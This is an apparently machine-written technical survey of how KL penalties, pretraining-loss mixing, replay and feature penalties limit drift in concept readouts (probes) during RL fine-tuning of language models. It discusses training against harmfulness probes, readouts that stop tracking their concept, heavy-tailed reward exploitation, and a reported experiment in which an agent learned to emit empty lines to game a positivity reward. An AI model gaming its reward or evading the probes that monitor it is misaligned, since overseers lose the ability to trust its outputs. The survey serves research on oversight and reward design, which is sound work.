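# Prediction losses and KL penalties as anchors for concept representations in reinforcement learning

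## Concept readouts, reward pressure and the losses used as anchors

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) at each point in a text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters to lower the next-token loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Then they train it further for particular purposes. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

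Predicting text well requires keeping track of what the text is about. A model continuing a story about an accident predicts better if its internal activity differs depending on whether someone comes to help, and researchers can often recover such distinctions from the activity alone. A concept representation is the pattern of activity by which a model encodes a concept. Its predictive role is defined by which inputs activate it and which predictions it changes.

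Later training can alter both, either by accident, since the same parameters serve many purposes, or because a developer computes the reward from the representation itself. This change is called drift. An anchor is any added loss or constraint meant to limit drift, usually by training the model to keep predicting well or to stay close to an earlier version of itself. It is far from clear that an anchor can preserve a representation's original function while the reward keeps favoring changes to it. The anchor may only slow the drift, and tying a model to its earlier version leaves it less room to improve.

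### From a concept to a score

Suppose a developer wants to reward a model for helping people and decides to read the reward from inside the network. The model processes a passage in which an old man has fallen in the street and a passer-by kneels beside him. At every token, each layer of the network holds an activation vector $h$, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A readout turns $h$ into a score for the concept "the person is being helped". The usual choice is linear:

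$$z(h) = w^\top h + b$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights the same length as $h$, $b$ is a constant, and a score above zero counts as "being helped". Researchers usually call a fitted readout like this a probe, and train it on labelled passages of both kinds. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a cruder method in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They took the mean activation over positive examples of a concept, subtracted the mean over negative ones, and used the difference as the concept's direction. They could then divide the distance between the two means after further training by the distance before it. A ratio below 1 meant that training had pushed the two classes closer together.

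Concept readouts rely on the linear representation hypothesis. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes its basic form, in which a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and the length of an activation's projection onto that direction gives the concept's strength. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which moving an activation along the direction must make the attribute more likely without changing causally unrelated attributes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that such statements are well defined only relative to a particular model, a location inside it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. "The direction for being helped" is therefore shorthand for a direction at one layer of one model, fitted on one set of passages.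 If every positive passage in that set contained the word "thanks", the readout may have picked up the word instead of the concept.

The direction that encodes a concept can also differ from the direction that reads it out. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose encoding directions are not at right angles. Linear readouts still recover both perfectly, because each feature's readout is at right angles to the other's encoding. Drift in one concept's encoding can therefore change another concept's score. For example, let the activation be $h = s_1 a_1 + s_2 a_2$, where $a_1$ encodes "being helped", $a_2$ encodes "grateful", and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their strengths. A good readout for "being helped" has $w^\top a_1 = 1$ and $w^\top a_2 = 0$, so it returns $s_1$ (leaving out $b$). If later training turns $a_2$ slightly,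 so that $w^\top a_2 = \varepsilon$, the same readout returns $s_1 + \varepsilon s_2$. The score now varies with the strength of "grateful", even though the encoding of "being helped" has not moved.

### Two routes from reward to representation

The more direct way to train on a readout is to differentiate through it. With the loss $\max(0,\, 1 - z(h))$, the derivative with respect to the activation is $-w$ while the score is below 1, so each training step pushes the activation along $w$. This happens both for the passage in which somebody stops and for the one in which nobody does, because the loss has no term for what happens in the passage.

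*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training a model against readouts for harmfulness fitted on its activations. The researchers let the model write answers and penalized every answer token whose score was not safely on the harmless side, sending the gradient back through the readout into the model. As an anchor, they added a KL penalty toward the base model (the model as it stood before this training). When they kept the readout frozen, training moved activations across its boundary, but the measured harmfulness of the answers stayed high. Refitting the readout after each model update reduced harmfulness substantially, and a new readout fitted on the selected trained models still separated harmful from harmless text about as well as one fitted on the base model. General ability held up throughout, and the anchor may have helped preserve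 it. But the anchor acted on answers to benign instructions, whereas the frozen readout was failing on harmful ones.

The other route is the policy gradient, the standard method of RL for language models. A sampled answer consists of discrete tokens, and the reward is a number that comes back from outside. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, give this as the reason for using policy gradients in the first place: neither the sampling nor the reward is differentiable. The update follows

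$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer that the model samples, $R$ the reward, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to that answer. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the derivative with respect to the parameters. No derivative of $R$ appears. Even if $R$ comes from the "being helped" readout, the update contains no term that moves activations along $w$. It makes high-scoring answers more probable, and activations change only because they take part in setting those probabilities. Any gaming of the readout therefore shows up first in the text, for instance as stories stuffed with whatever phrases make the score jump.

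In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built a reward of this type to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. Their probes graded the model's corrections and retractions using activations from a frozen copy of the original model, not the model in training. After 360 training steps, the team used the same probes to select answers, once with the frozen copy's activations and once with the trained model's own. The rates of successful correction and retraction were essentially the same either way. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only one training run, and the reward never used the trained model's own activations, so training put little pressure on them to change in ways the probes couldn't read. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more optimization could change the result.

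### The anchors written out

The most common anchor is the KL penalty, which developers subtract from the reward:

$$R_{\text{KL}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the answer's probability under a frozen reference model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Averaged over answers that the trained model samples, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is zero only when their probabilities agree. In practice, programs spread the penalty over the tokens, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. A token to which the trained model gives probability 0.5 and the reference 0.05 adds a penalty of $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. Another textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), calls the KL penalty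 the most popular form of regularization in RL from human feedback as of 2026, and notes that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model. In that case, the penalty preserves the behaviour of a model that has already been through SFT, which may differ from that of the original predictor.

Some implementations of the KL penalty do not pull the policy toward the reference. Developers can put the log-ratio into the reward, as above, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly. Shah and colleagues show that in the loss its expected gradient is $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. On average, the term therefore has no anchoring effect at any $\beta$. When they trained two open models on mathematics this way, Qwen2.5-7B became unstable at two of the four weights they tried and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct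 at three. Putting the same log-ratio in the reward gave an unbiased gradient and stable training. A report of "a KL penalty" is therefore incomplete unless it states whether the log-ratio was in the reward or the loss.

Pretraining-loss mixing (PTX), which OpenAI introduced with its InstructGPT models, adds ordinary prediction to the objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[ R_{\text{KL}}(x,y) \big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{d \sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[ \log \pi_\theta(d) \big]$$

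$J$ is the quantity that training maximizes, $D_{\text{pre}}$ is a collection of pretraining text, $d$ a document from it, and $\gamma$ the weight. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves PTX as the only anchor. Replay generalizes the idea to any store of old data. It adds to the new training loss the term

$$\rho\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{\text{old}}}\big[ -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

where $D_{\text{old}}$ holds examples from an earlier stage, such as the dialogues used in SFT, and $\rho$ is again a weight.

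A feature penalty acts on the activations themselves:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[ \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2 \big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[ \big( w^\top (h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)) \big)^2 \big]$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the current activation on input $x$, $h_0(x)$ is the earlier model's activation on the same input, $D$ is the chosen set of inputs and $\lambda$ is the weight. The left-hand form penalizes any change in a layer's activations, while the right-hand form penalizes only changes along the readout's direction. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) uses a similar formula for a different purpose. A separate frozen network computes features of the text that the model generates, and training brings their average closer to the features of a real continuation. This constrains the text but not the activations that produce it.

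| Anchor | Inputs on which it acts | What it holds in place | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Usually the model's own answers to training prompts | The output probabilities of a frozen model | Internal activity; predictions on text the model does not write |
| PTX | Ordinary text | The quality of prediction | Internal activity; most of the behaviour on training prompts |
| Replay | Stored examples | The fit to those examples | Internal activity; whatever the store lacks |
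| Feature penalty | Any chosen inputs | Activations, or one score computed from them | The use that later layers make of them |

The KL penalty and PTX both penalize a KL divergence, but in opposite directions and toward different targets. PTX uses next-token loss, whose expected value equals the entropy of the text, which training cannot change, plus the KL divergence from the text's distribution to the model's. The KL penalty uses the divergence from the model's distribution to the frozen base model's. Suppose the base model wrongly treats a paid carer's visit as no help at all. The KL penalty discourages correcting this mistake because it penalizes any departure from the frozen model, while PTX encourages the correction wherever it improves prediction.

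The two anchors also cover different passages. If the reward favours rescue stories, the model soon writes few stories of neglect. The KL penalty discourages that shift in output, but it barely constrains how the model would continue a story of neglect written by someone else, because such stories now rarely appear among the model's samples. Pretraining text still contains them, so a prediction loss on that text covers them. Developers can close part of this gap by computing the KL divergence on a fixed pool of answers, as the harmfulness experiments did.

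### Three tests of an anchor

Tracking is the requirement that the readout still follows the concept. To test it, researchers freeze the readout fitted on the base model, apply it to the trained model, and compare it with a newly fitted readout. The inputs must stay the same. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses the same task-solution pairs at every checkpoint, so that a change in score reflects a change in the model rather than in the text it writes.

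A frozen readout can also keep ranking cases correctly after its original cutoff stops working. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tracked a probe for whether a problem's answer was derivable, with positive scores meaning that it was. In ten runs whose training ended in what the paper calls collapse, underivable problems came to average between +2 and +13, so the original cutoff would classify them as derivable. Derivable problems still scored higher, averaging +22 to +27, and the ranking largely held. The area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one, was still 0.92 to 0.99. An alarm set at the old cutoff would fail, but a policy-gradient reward would be less affected, since the algorithm usually subtracts a baseline, which cancels out a uniform shift.

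Use is the requirement that the representation still affects predictions as it did before. Being able to read a concept out does not establish this. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found final-layer activations from which a probe could recover the count accurately but which no longer influenced the answer, and middle-layer activations that changed the answer when the researchers swapped them, although probes recovered little from them. The test therefore has to intervene. A method that *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced removes the property and measures the damage. For a single direction, the removal, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, projects the activation onto the space at right angles to $w$:

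$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If the base model relied on the direction, removing it should make "he thanked her" a less likely continuation of the street scene. An anchor passes if the same removal has similar effects after reward training. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists the controls that a fair test needs. One is removing an equal amount of random information, to show that the damage comes from losing this particular property. Another is restoring the property to see whether performance recovers.

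Levelling off means that drift stops growing while the reward pressure continues. Detecting it takes measurements at many checkpoints. Continued pressure has to be checked too, because the loss $\max(0,\, 1 - z(h))$ has no gradient once every score has reached 1, so drift may stop because the pressure has gone and not because of the anchor. Behaviour is a poor substitute for internal measurements for this purpose. Elcock and colleagues saw some behaviours partly recover late in SFT while the model's representations kept moving further from the original ones.

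An anchor can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose training rotates all the activations at a layer and gives the next layer the reverse rotation. The output probabilities stay the same, so neither the KL penalty nor the PTX loss changes, and the concept, once located in its new direction, still plays the same role in prediction. But the frozen "being helped" readout now gives meaningless scores. A strong feature penalty at that layer would have prevented this, but later layers can still stop using the direction. The readout then still scores the street scene correctly, though the model no longer predicts that the old man will be grateful. Drift can also level off too late, when the score already tracks the word "thanks" more closely than it tracks help.

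Much of the available evidence comes from an easier case, in which training does not reward the concepts being measured. Elcock and colleagues, for example, trained models on mathematics and programming and then measured directions for refusal, sycophancy and other concepts. Such work can show how much incidental damage an anchor prevents, but not what happens when training rewards every increase in the readout's score. Sometimes training barely changes the model's activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) set aside a group of RL-trained models because their activations on the test prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models', which made them a poor test of whether a probe still works after activations change.

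## When an opposing loss stops drift and when it only delays it

The reward and the anchor update the model in the same training steps. Treating them as two opposing forces lets us calculate when drift ends and how long that takes.

Let $u$ be the distance that training has moved the model along one direction, either in its parameters or in a layer's activations, with $u = 0$ at the base model. The reward pushes along this direction with a constant force $g$. The anchor adds the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda k u^2$, where $\lambda$ is its weight and $k$ its curvature, meaning how sharply the loss climbs as the model moves away. Gradient descent in small steps then gives

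$$\frac{du}{dt} = g - \lambda k u$$

At the start the anchor exerts no pull, because its loss is flat at $u = 0$. The pull grows with distance until it equals the push, so the movement ends at $g/(\lambda k)$. Solving the equation gives the path:

$$u(t) = \frac{g}{\lambda k}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda k t}\right)$$

For example, suppose $g = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, and consider two directions that the "being helped" readout weights equally. Prediction depends heavily on one ($k = 10$) and hardly at all on the other ($k = 0.01$). The last row of the table shows a direction that the anchor doesn't affect, so it also shows what happens with no anchor.

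| Curvature $k$ | Distance at $t = 10$ | Distance at $t = 100$ | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 63 | 100 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |

By $t = 10$, the first direction has long stopped moving. The second has moved 9.5, compared with 10 without any anchor, and accounts for about 99% of the rise in the readout's score. The same mechanism therefore holds the first direction and slows the second, because their curvatures differ. A direction takes a few multiples of $1/(\lambda k)$ to settle. This quantity is 0.1 for the first direction and 100 for the second, so a run that ends at $t = 10$ can't show whether the second would ever have levelled off.

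The anchor's loss is a weak signal of drift. At $t = 10$ it has risen by 0.05 along the first direction and by 0.45 along the second, which is about nine times the loss for 95 times the distance. A larger weight reduces the drift, but limiting movement along the second direction to 0.1 takes $\lambda = 1000$. That also limits movement along the first to 0.0001, and the model may need that direction to learn the task.

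### What sets the curvature

Curvature measures how much prediction depends on a direction, on the data where the developer computes the anchor. For a KL penalty this is exact to second order. If the parameters move by a small step $\delta$, the divergence from the starting model is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F \delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\top\big]$$

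where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Along a single direction, $k$ is the average squared change in an answer's log-probability per unit of movement. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a quadratic cost of this kind to work out how much each layer contributes to the total.

For PTX, $k$ is the second derivative of next-token loss on the pretraining text. Near a minimum of the loss, the Fisher matrix approximates these second derivatives (*FISH-Tuning*, 2025), but the two are not identical in general (*Loss-Parameterized Fisher Width Along Learning Trajectories*, 2026). A base model that has already been through SFT may not be at the minimum, in which case PTX itself pulls the model back toward ordinary text from the first step.

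The choice of data can matter more than any of this. Suppose one in a thousand of the anchor's texts is about people in need, and the "being helped" direction has a curvature of 10 on those texts and zero on the rest. The average curvature is then 0.01. The same concept, with the same predictive role, stops drifting at 0.1 if the developer computes the anchor on accident stories and drifts toward 100 if the anchor uses general text.

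*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) applies the same approximation to forgetting, which for small changes grows with the squared distance moved times the curvature in that direction. It recommends pretraining models to have low curvature so that fine-tuning does less damage to earlier abilities. For a frozen readout, however, low curvature is a problem because the activations can move far before the prediction loss rises noticeably.

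The push depends on how the reward reaches the representation. Differentiating through the readout pushes the representation along $w$ whether or not prediction uses that direction, as in the example. A policy gradient works through the probabilities of sampled answers, so it can't push along a direction that leaves those probabilities unchanged. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the push near the base model is at most $\sigma_r \sqrt{k}$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the reward and $k$ is the curvature of a KL penalty computed on the same samples. With $\sigma_r = 1$ and $k = 0.01$, the push is at most 0.1, and by $t = 10$ the second direction has moved less than 1. PTX gives no such bound, because a direction can strongly affect answers to the training prompts without affecting predictions on pretraining documents.

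Some evidence suggests that RL does move models where curvature is low. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks mathematics answers or runs tests on code. In published models, RLVR left 36% to 92% of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for SFT. Five RLVR runs from one base model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights, and the changes avoided the directions in which the weight matrices are strongest. The paper's explanation is that each RL step stays close in KL to the previous model, and the pretrained network's geometry steers these small steps toward low curvature. This explanation also covers runs without an explicit KL penalty. Part of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding, though, and largely disappears at a higher learning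 rate. The study also measured only weights, so it doesn't show how far any concept readout moved.

The force calculation holds only near the base model. It assumes a quadratic anchor loss, a constant push and directions that don't interact, and real training violates all three. The push from a capped readout loss can fall to zero, while a policy gradient can push harder as high-scoring answers become more common in the samples. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) allows the Fisher matrix to change during fine-tuning, so that the sensitive directions rotate. Its scaling results still hold with modest corrections, provided the matrix changes at most in proportion to the distance moved and the model stays within a fixed radius. A predicted displacement of 100 probably lies outside any such radius, so it shows only that the anchor won't stop the drift near the base model, not where the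 drift will end.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The KL penalty also has an exact solution that needs no quadratic approximation. For one prompt, with $r(y)$ the reward for answer $y$, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Define a new distribution by multiplying each base probability by the exponential of its reward and rescaling so that the total is one:

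$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states this identity, which requires only that $Z$ be finite. The formula determines the output probabilities but not the internal activity that produces them.

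Suppose the base model gives an answer probability 0.0001, and that answer earns 10 more reward than every other. At $\beta = 1$, its odds grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,026, and its probability becomes $2.2026/(2.2026 + 0.9999)$, or 69%. Doubling the penalty's weight to $\beta = 2$ reduces the factor to $e^5$, about 148, and the probability to 1.5%.

In the force calculation, the optimum is a resting point, where the answer's log-odds have risen by exactly $r/\beta$ and stop changing. The answer's rarity doesn't change this, because a low base probability weakens the reward's push and the penalty's pull equally, but it does increase the time needed to get there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that nobody computes the exact optimum for a large language model, whose individual answers can have astronomically small probabilities. Training uses samples instead, and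 a run that draws 1,000 answers from the base model has a 90% chance of never producing the answer in this example. Its developers might then think the anchor had prevented a behaviour that the run had not sampled.

*When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) analyses a case where the push weakens as the model approaches its target. The base distribution is a mixture of bell curves, and the reward is minus the squared distance to a target point. At the optimum, the centre of a bell curve with variance $\sigma_0^2$ has moved a fraction $\sigma_0^2/(\sigma_0^2 + \beta/2)$ of the way to the target. With $\beta = 2$, a narrow curve of variance 0.01 moves 1% of the way and a wide one of variance 100 moves 99%. Curvature here is one over the variance, so the narrow and wide curves correspond to the high- and low-curvature directions in the two-direction example, but here both stop at a definite point.

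Reversing the divergence considerably changes how far the policy drifts. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses an anchor that adds $\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log \pi(y)]$ to the reward. This is a prediction loss on the base model's own text, so PTX has the same form wherever its documents cover the same situations as the reward. If the best strategy beats all others by at least $\Delta$, the others have a total probability of at most $\beta(1 - \nu)/\Delta$, where $\nu$ is the base model's probability of the best strategy. In the example above, the favoured answer rises to about 90% at $\beta = 1$ and about 80% at $\beta = 2$, compared with 69% and 1.5% under the ordinary KL penalty.

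A prediction loss is therefore much weaker than a KL penalty at stopping a rare answer from taking over, but it is better at keeping some probability on the other answers. If the reward advantage were 100 at $\beta = 1$, the other answers would still hold about 1% of the probability under the prediction loss and almost none under the KL penalty. *ARMOR* (2026) describes the same weakness of the usual KL penalty in RL runs on language models, where it penalizes a model for producing text that is unlikely under the reference but not for abandoning a valid kind of answer altogether.

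Some implementations also cap the log-ratio inside the penalty to reduce noise. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows that this leaves an error in the objective that more data doesn't remove. In the example, with $\beta = 1$ and a cap of 5, the penalty on the answer can never exceed 5, while its reward is 10. The KL term has no curvature beyond the cap, and the answer's optimal probability rises from 69% to over 99%.

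### Reward as evidence

The optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this is the right way to understand the penalty. The base model is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the likelihood and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. A larger $\beta$ means trusting the reward less. In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999 and the evidence favours the answer by a factor of 22,026, so the posterior odds are 2.2 to 1.

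Their derivation introduces a yes-or-no variable for whether a text is "optimal", with probability $e^{r(y)}$, so rewards can never exceed zero. The KL-penalized objective at $\beta = 1$ is then a lower bound on the log-probability that the model's text is optimal, and training raises that bound. This is a form of variational inference, which searches the distributions a model can represent for the one closest to the true posterior.

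Korbak and colleagues contrast this with reward maximization alone, whose optimum puts all probability on the single highest-scoring text. This collapse would happen even with a flawless reward and perfect exploration, so they treat it as a fault of the objective. They also argue that the benefit comes from minimizing a divergence and that RL is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. As evidence, they cite non-RL methods that minimize other divergences and perform comparably.

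Under the Bayesian reading, two texts with equal reward keep the relative probabilities that the base model gave them. If the reward is the "being helped" score, two rescue stories with the same score stay as likely relative to each other as before. But errors in the score carry over into the posterior. If the readout wrongly gives a high score to a story stuffed with "thanks", that score counts as strong evidence, and the story becomes too likely.

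Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does little to help choose $\beta$ and doesn't explain why average reward in one set of experiments grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adopts the Bayesian reading but notes that, in practice, an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. Later work extends the equivalence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) extends the framework to learning from examples in the prompt.

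*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a less favourable view of the KL term. It argues that maximizing expected reward pushes the model toward a single outcome and that the KL term only opposes this pressure, which is why $\beta$ needs such careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which removes the pressure and leaves the KL term only to keep the model near its reference.

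### When extreme rewards are cheap

The condition that $Z$ is finite matters when the reward has errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the base model's rewards have a heavy upper tail, some policies can reach any chosen average reward with a KL divergence from the base model arbitrarily close to zero.

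To prove this by construction, we choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of scoring above it from $q(t)$ to $c/t$, with no other change except rescaling. Answers above the threshold score at least $t$, so the average score rises by roughly $c$ or more. The KL divergence is about $(c/t)\log\big((c/t)/q(t)\big)$. The table shows this calculation for $c = 10$ with two illustrative tails.

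| Base chance of a reward above $t$ | Threshold $t$ | Rise in average reward | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t^{-3}$ (heavy) | 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 |
| $t^{-3}$ (heavy) | 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light) | 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light) | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the model can raise its reward through ever rarer and more extreme answers while its KL divergence from the base model falls toward zero. If the true value $V$ is light-tailed, the average of $V$ then returns to the base model's level even as the reward keeps rising. $Z$ is infinite at every $\beta$, so the KL-penalized objective has no optimum.

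Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the penalty raises the true value without bound if $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, $V$ has no upper limit and the reward is continuous. Their measurements suggest that existing reward models have light tails. They used two open reward models to score 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts from a chat model, and the distributions were consistent with light tails. A search for adversarial inputs found only a modest score. Producing the best input 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the reward by roughly 0.02. They did not search all possible texts, and they stress that low-KL exploitation is one family of high-reward policies, which actual training may never reach.

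The theorem does not apply to bounded rewards, such as a pass-or-fail check or a capped readout score. Kwa and colleagues mention capping as a remedy but warn that it can misstate the goal when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, capped rewards would give a trading program no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

Independence is the shakier assumption, because a readout that has partly learned the word "thanks" may well have its largest errors where help is absent. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes cases where over-optimizing a measure is useless from cases where it does harm, and traces the difference to the tail of the error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) then drops the independence assumption. When goal and error are jointly Gaussian and the goal has the larger variance,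 selecting for ever higher scores still raises the goal without limit, whatever the correlation, even though the score becomes less and less informative about the goal. In a heavy-tailed example from the same paper, where large errors occur with low values of the goal, the same selection drives the goal to its minimum.

The Gaussian case also shows the effect of $\beta$ when the error $X$ varies more than the true value $V$. At the KL optimum, the average of $V$ shifts by $\big(\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Cov}(V, X)\big)/\beta$. If $V$ has variance 1, $X$ has variance 4 and their covariance is $-1.5$, the reward rises by $2/\beta$ while the true value falls by $0.5/\beta$. This happens even though both tails are light and the penalty works as designed. Doubling $\beta$ halves the fall in true value, but no value of $\beta$ makes the true value rise.

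The most direct reply to the heavy-tail result is to replace the KL divergence. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the Rényi divergence, which raises the ratio of new to old probability to a power and so penalizes large increases far more. In the heavy-tailed rows of the table, the order-2 divergence is 11.5 nats at the lower threshold and 18.4 at the higher one, so the penalty grows as the trick becomes more extreme. They prove that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence limits the reward gain for tails heavier than exponential, though the theorem doesn't extend to power laws such as $t^{-3}$.

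The experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, for up to 1,500 steps against a small reward model, and used a stronger reward model's score as a proxy for true value. Because ordinary reward scores looked light-tailed, the experiments made the tails heavier by raising the scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. Under the KL penalty, the training reward then generally kept rising as the model moved away from its reference, while the stronger model's score rose and later collapsed. Higher-order Rényi penalties kept the two scores more closely in step. Because the heavy tails were artificial and the proxy for true value was also a reward model, the results are better evidence for the mechanism than for its presence in current training.

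### A reference model that cannot rule things out

The reference model can be flawed, as well as the reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a base model that imitates trusted people. Staying close to that model does not always keep a trained model close to the people. Suppose the people never take a certain action, the base model takes it with probability 0.001, and the trained model copies the base model exactly. The trained model's KL divergence from the base model is then zero, and the people's divergence from the base model is about 0.001, but the trained model's divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

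Their main theorem concerns an idealized predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more prior weight. For any program that describes how the people behave, a slightly longer one describes identical behaviour until some event that has never yet occurred, and near-optimal pursuit of reward afterwards. The predictor cannot distinguish the two programs using data from before the event. If the switch adds $\Delta$ bits to the program, the predictor must keep about $2^{-\Delta}$ of its weight on the longer program, and an RL agent can adopt the switched behaviour with a KL divergence of about $\Delta$ bits over its entire lifetime. For a 30-bit switch, this is about 21 nats.

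The added length depends on how simply one can describe the reward, the event and one technical quantity. More training data helps only by using up the simple events, which Cohen and colleagues prove happens extraordinarily slowly. The conclusion is alarming only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, which they argue separately. It also assumes ideal inference, which no real language model performs.

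They tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a chat, the base model wrote the student's, and the agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. They first tried the standard constant penalty per token. The reward from one strategy far outweighed this penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent that stopped the agent from learning anything. This resembles the jump from 1.5% to 69% between two nearby values of $\beta$. So they switched to a fixed KL budget for each 256-token episode.

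With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to produce empty lines. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and gives a reward of 0.5, and staying silent lets many such replies fit into one episode. The agent used most of its budget on the first few empty lines. After that, the base model also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behaviour with moderate success. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

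A KL budget of 10 nats lets an agent always produce a behaviour to which the base model gives a probability of one in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers keep meeting a student's worries with silence in even that fraction of real conversations. The base model therefore made silence more likely than it is among real teachers, and the agent exploited the difference. Lengthening the episodes at the same total budget lowered the KL per token, but silence remained at least as common. KL per token can thus be low and flat even after behaviour has changed completely, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total. The experiment does not test one step of the theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

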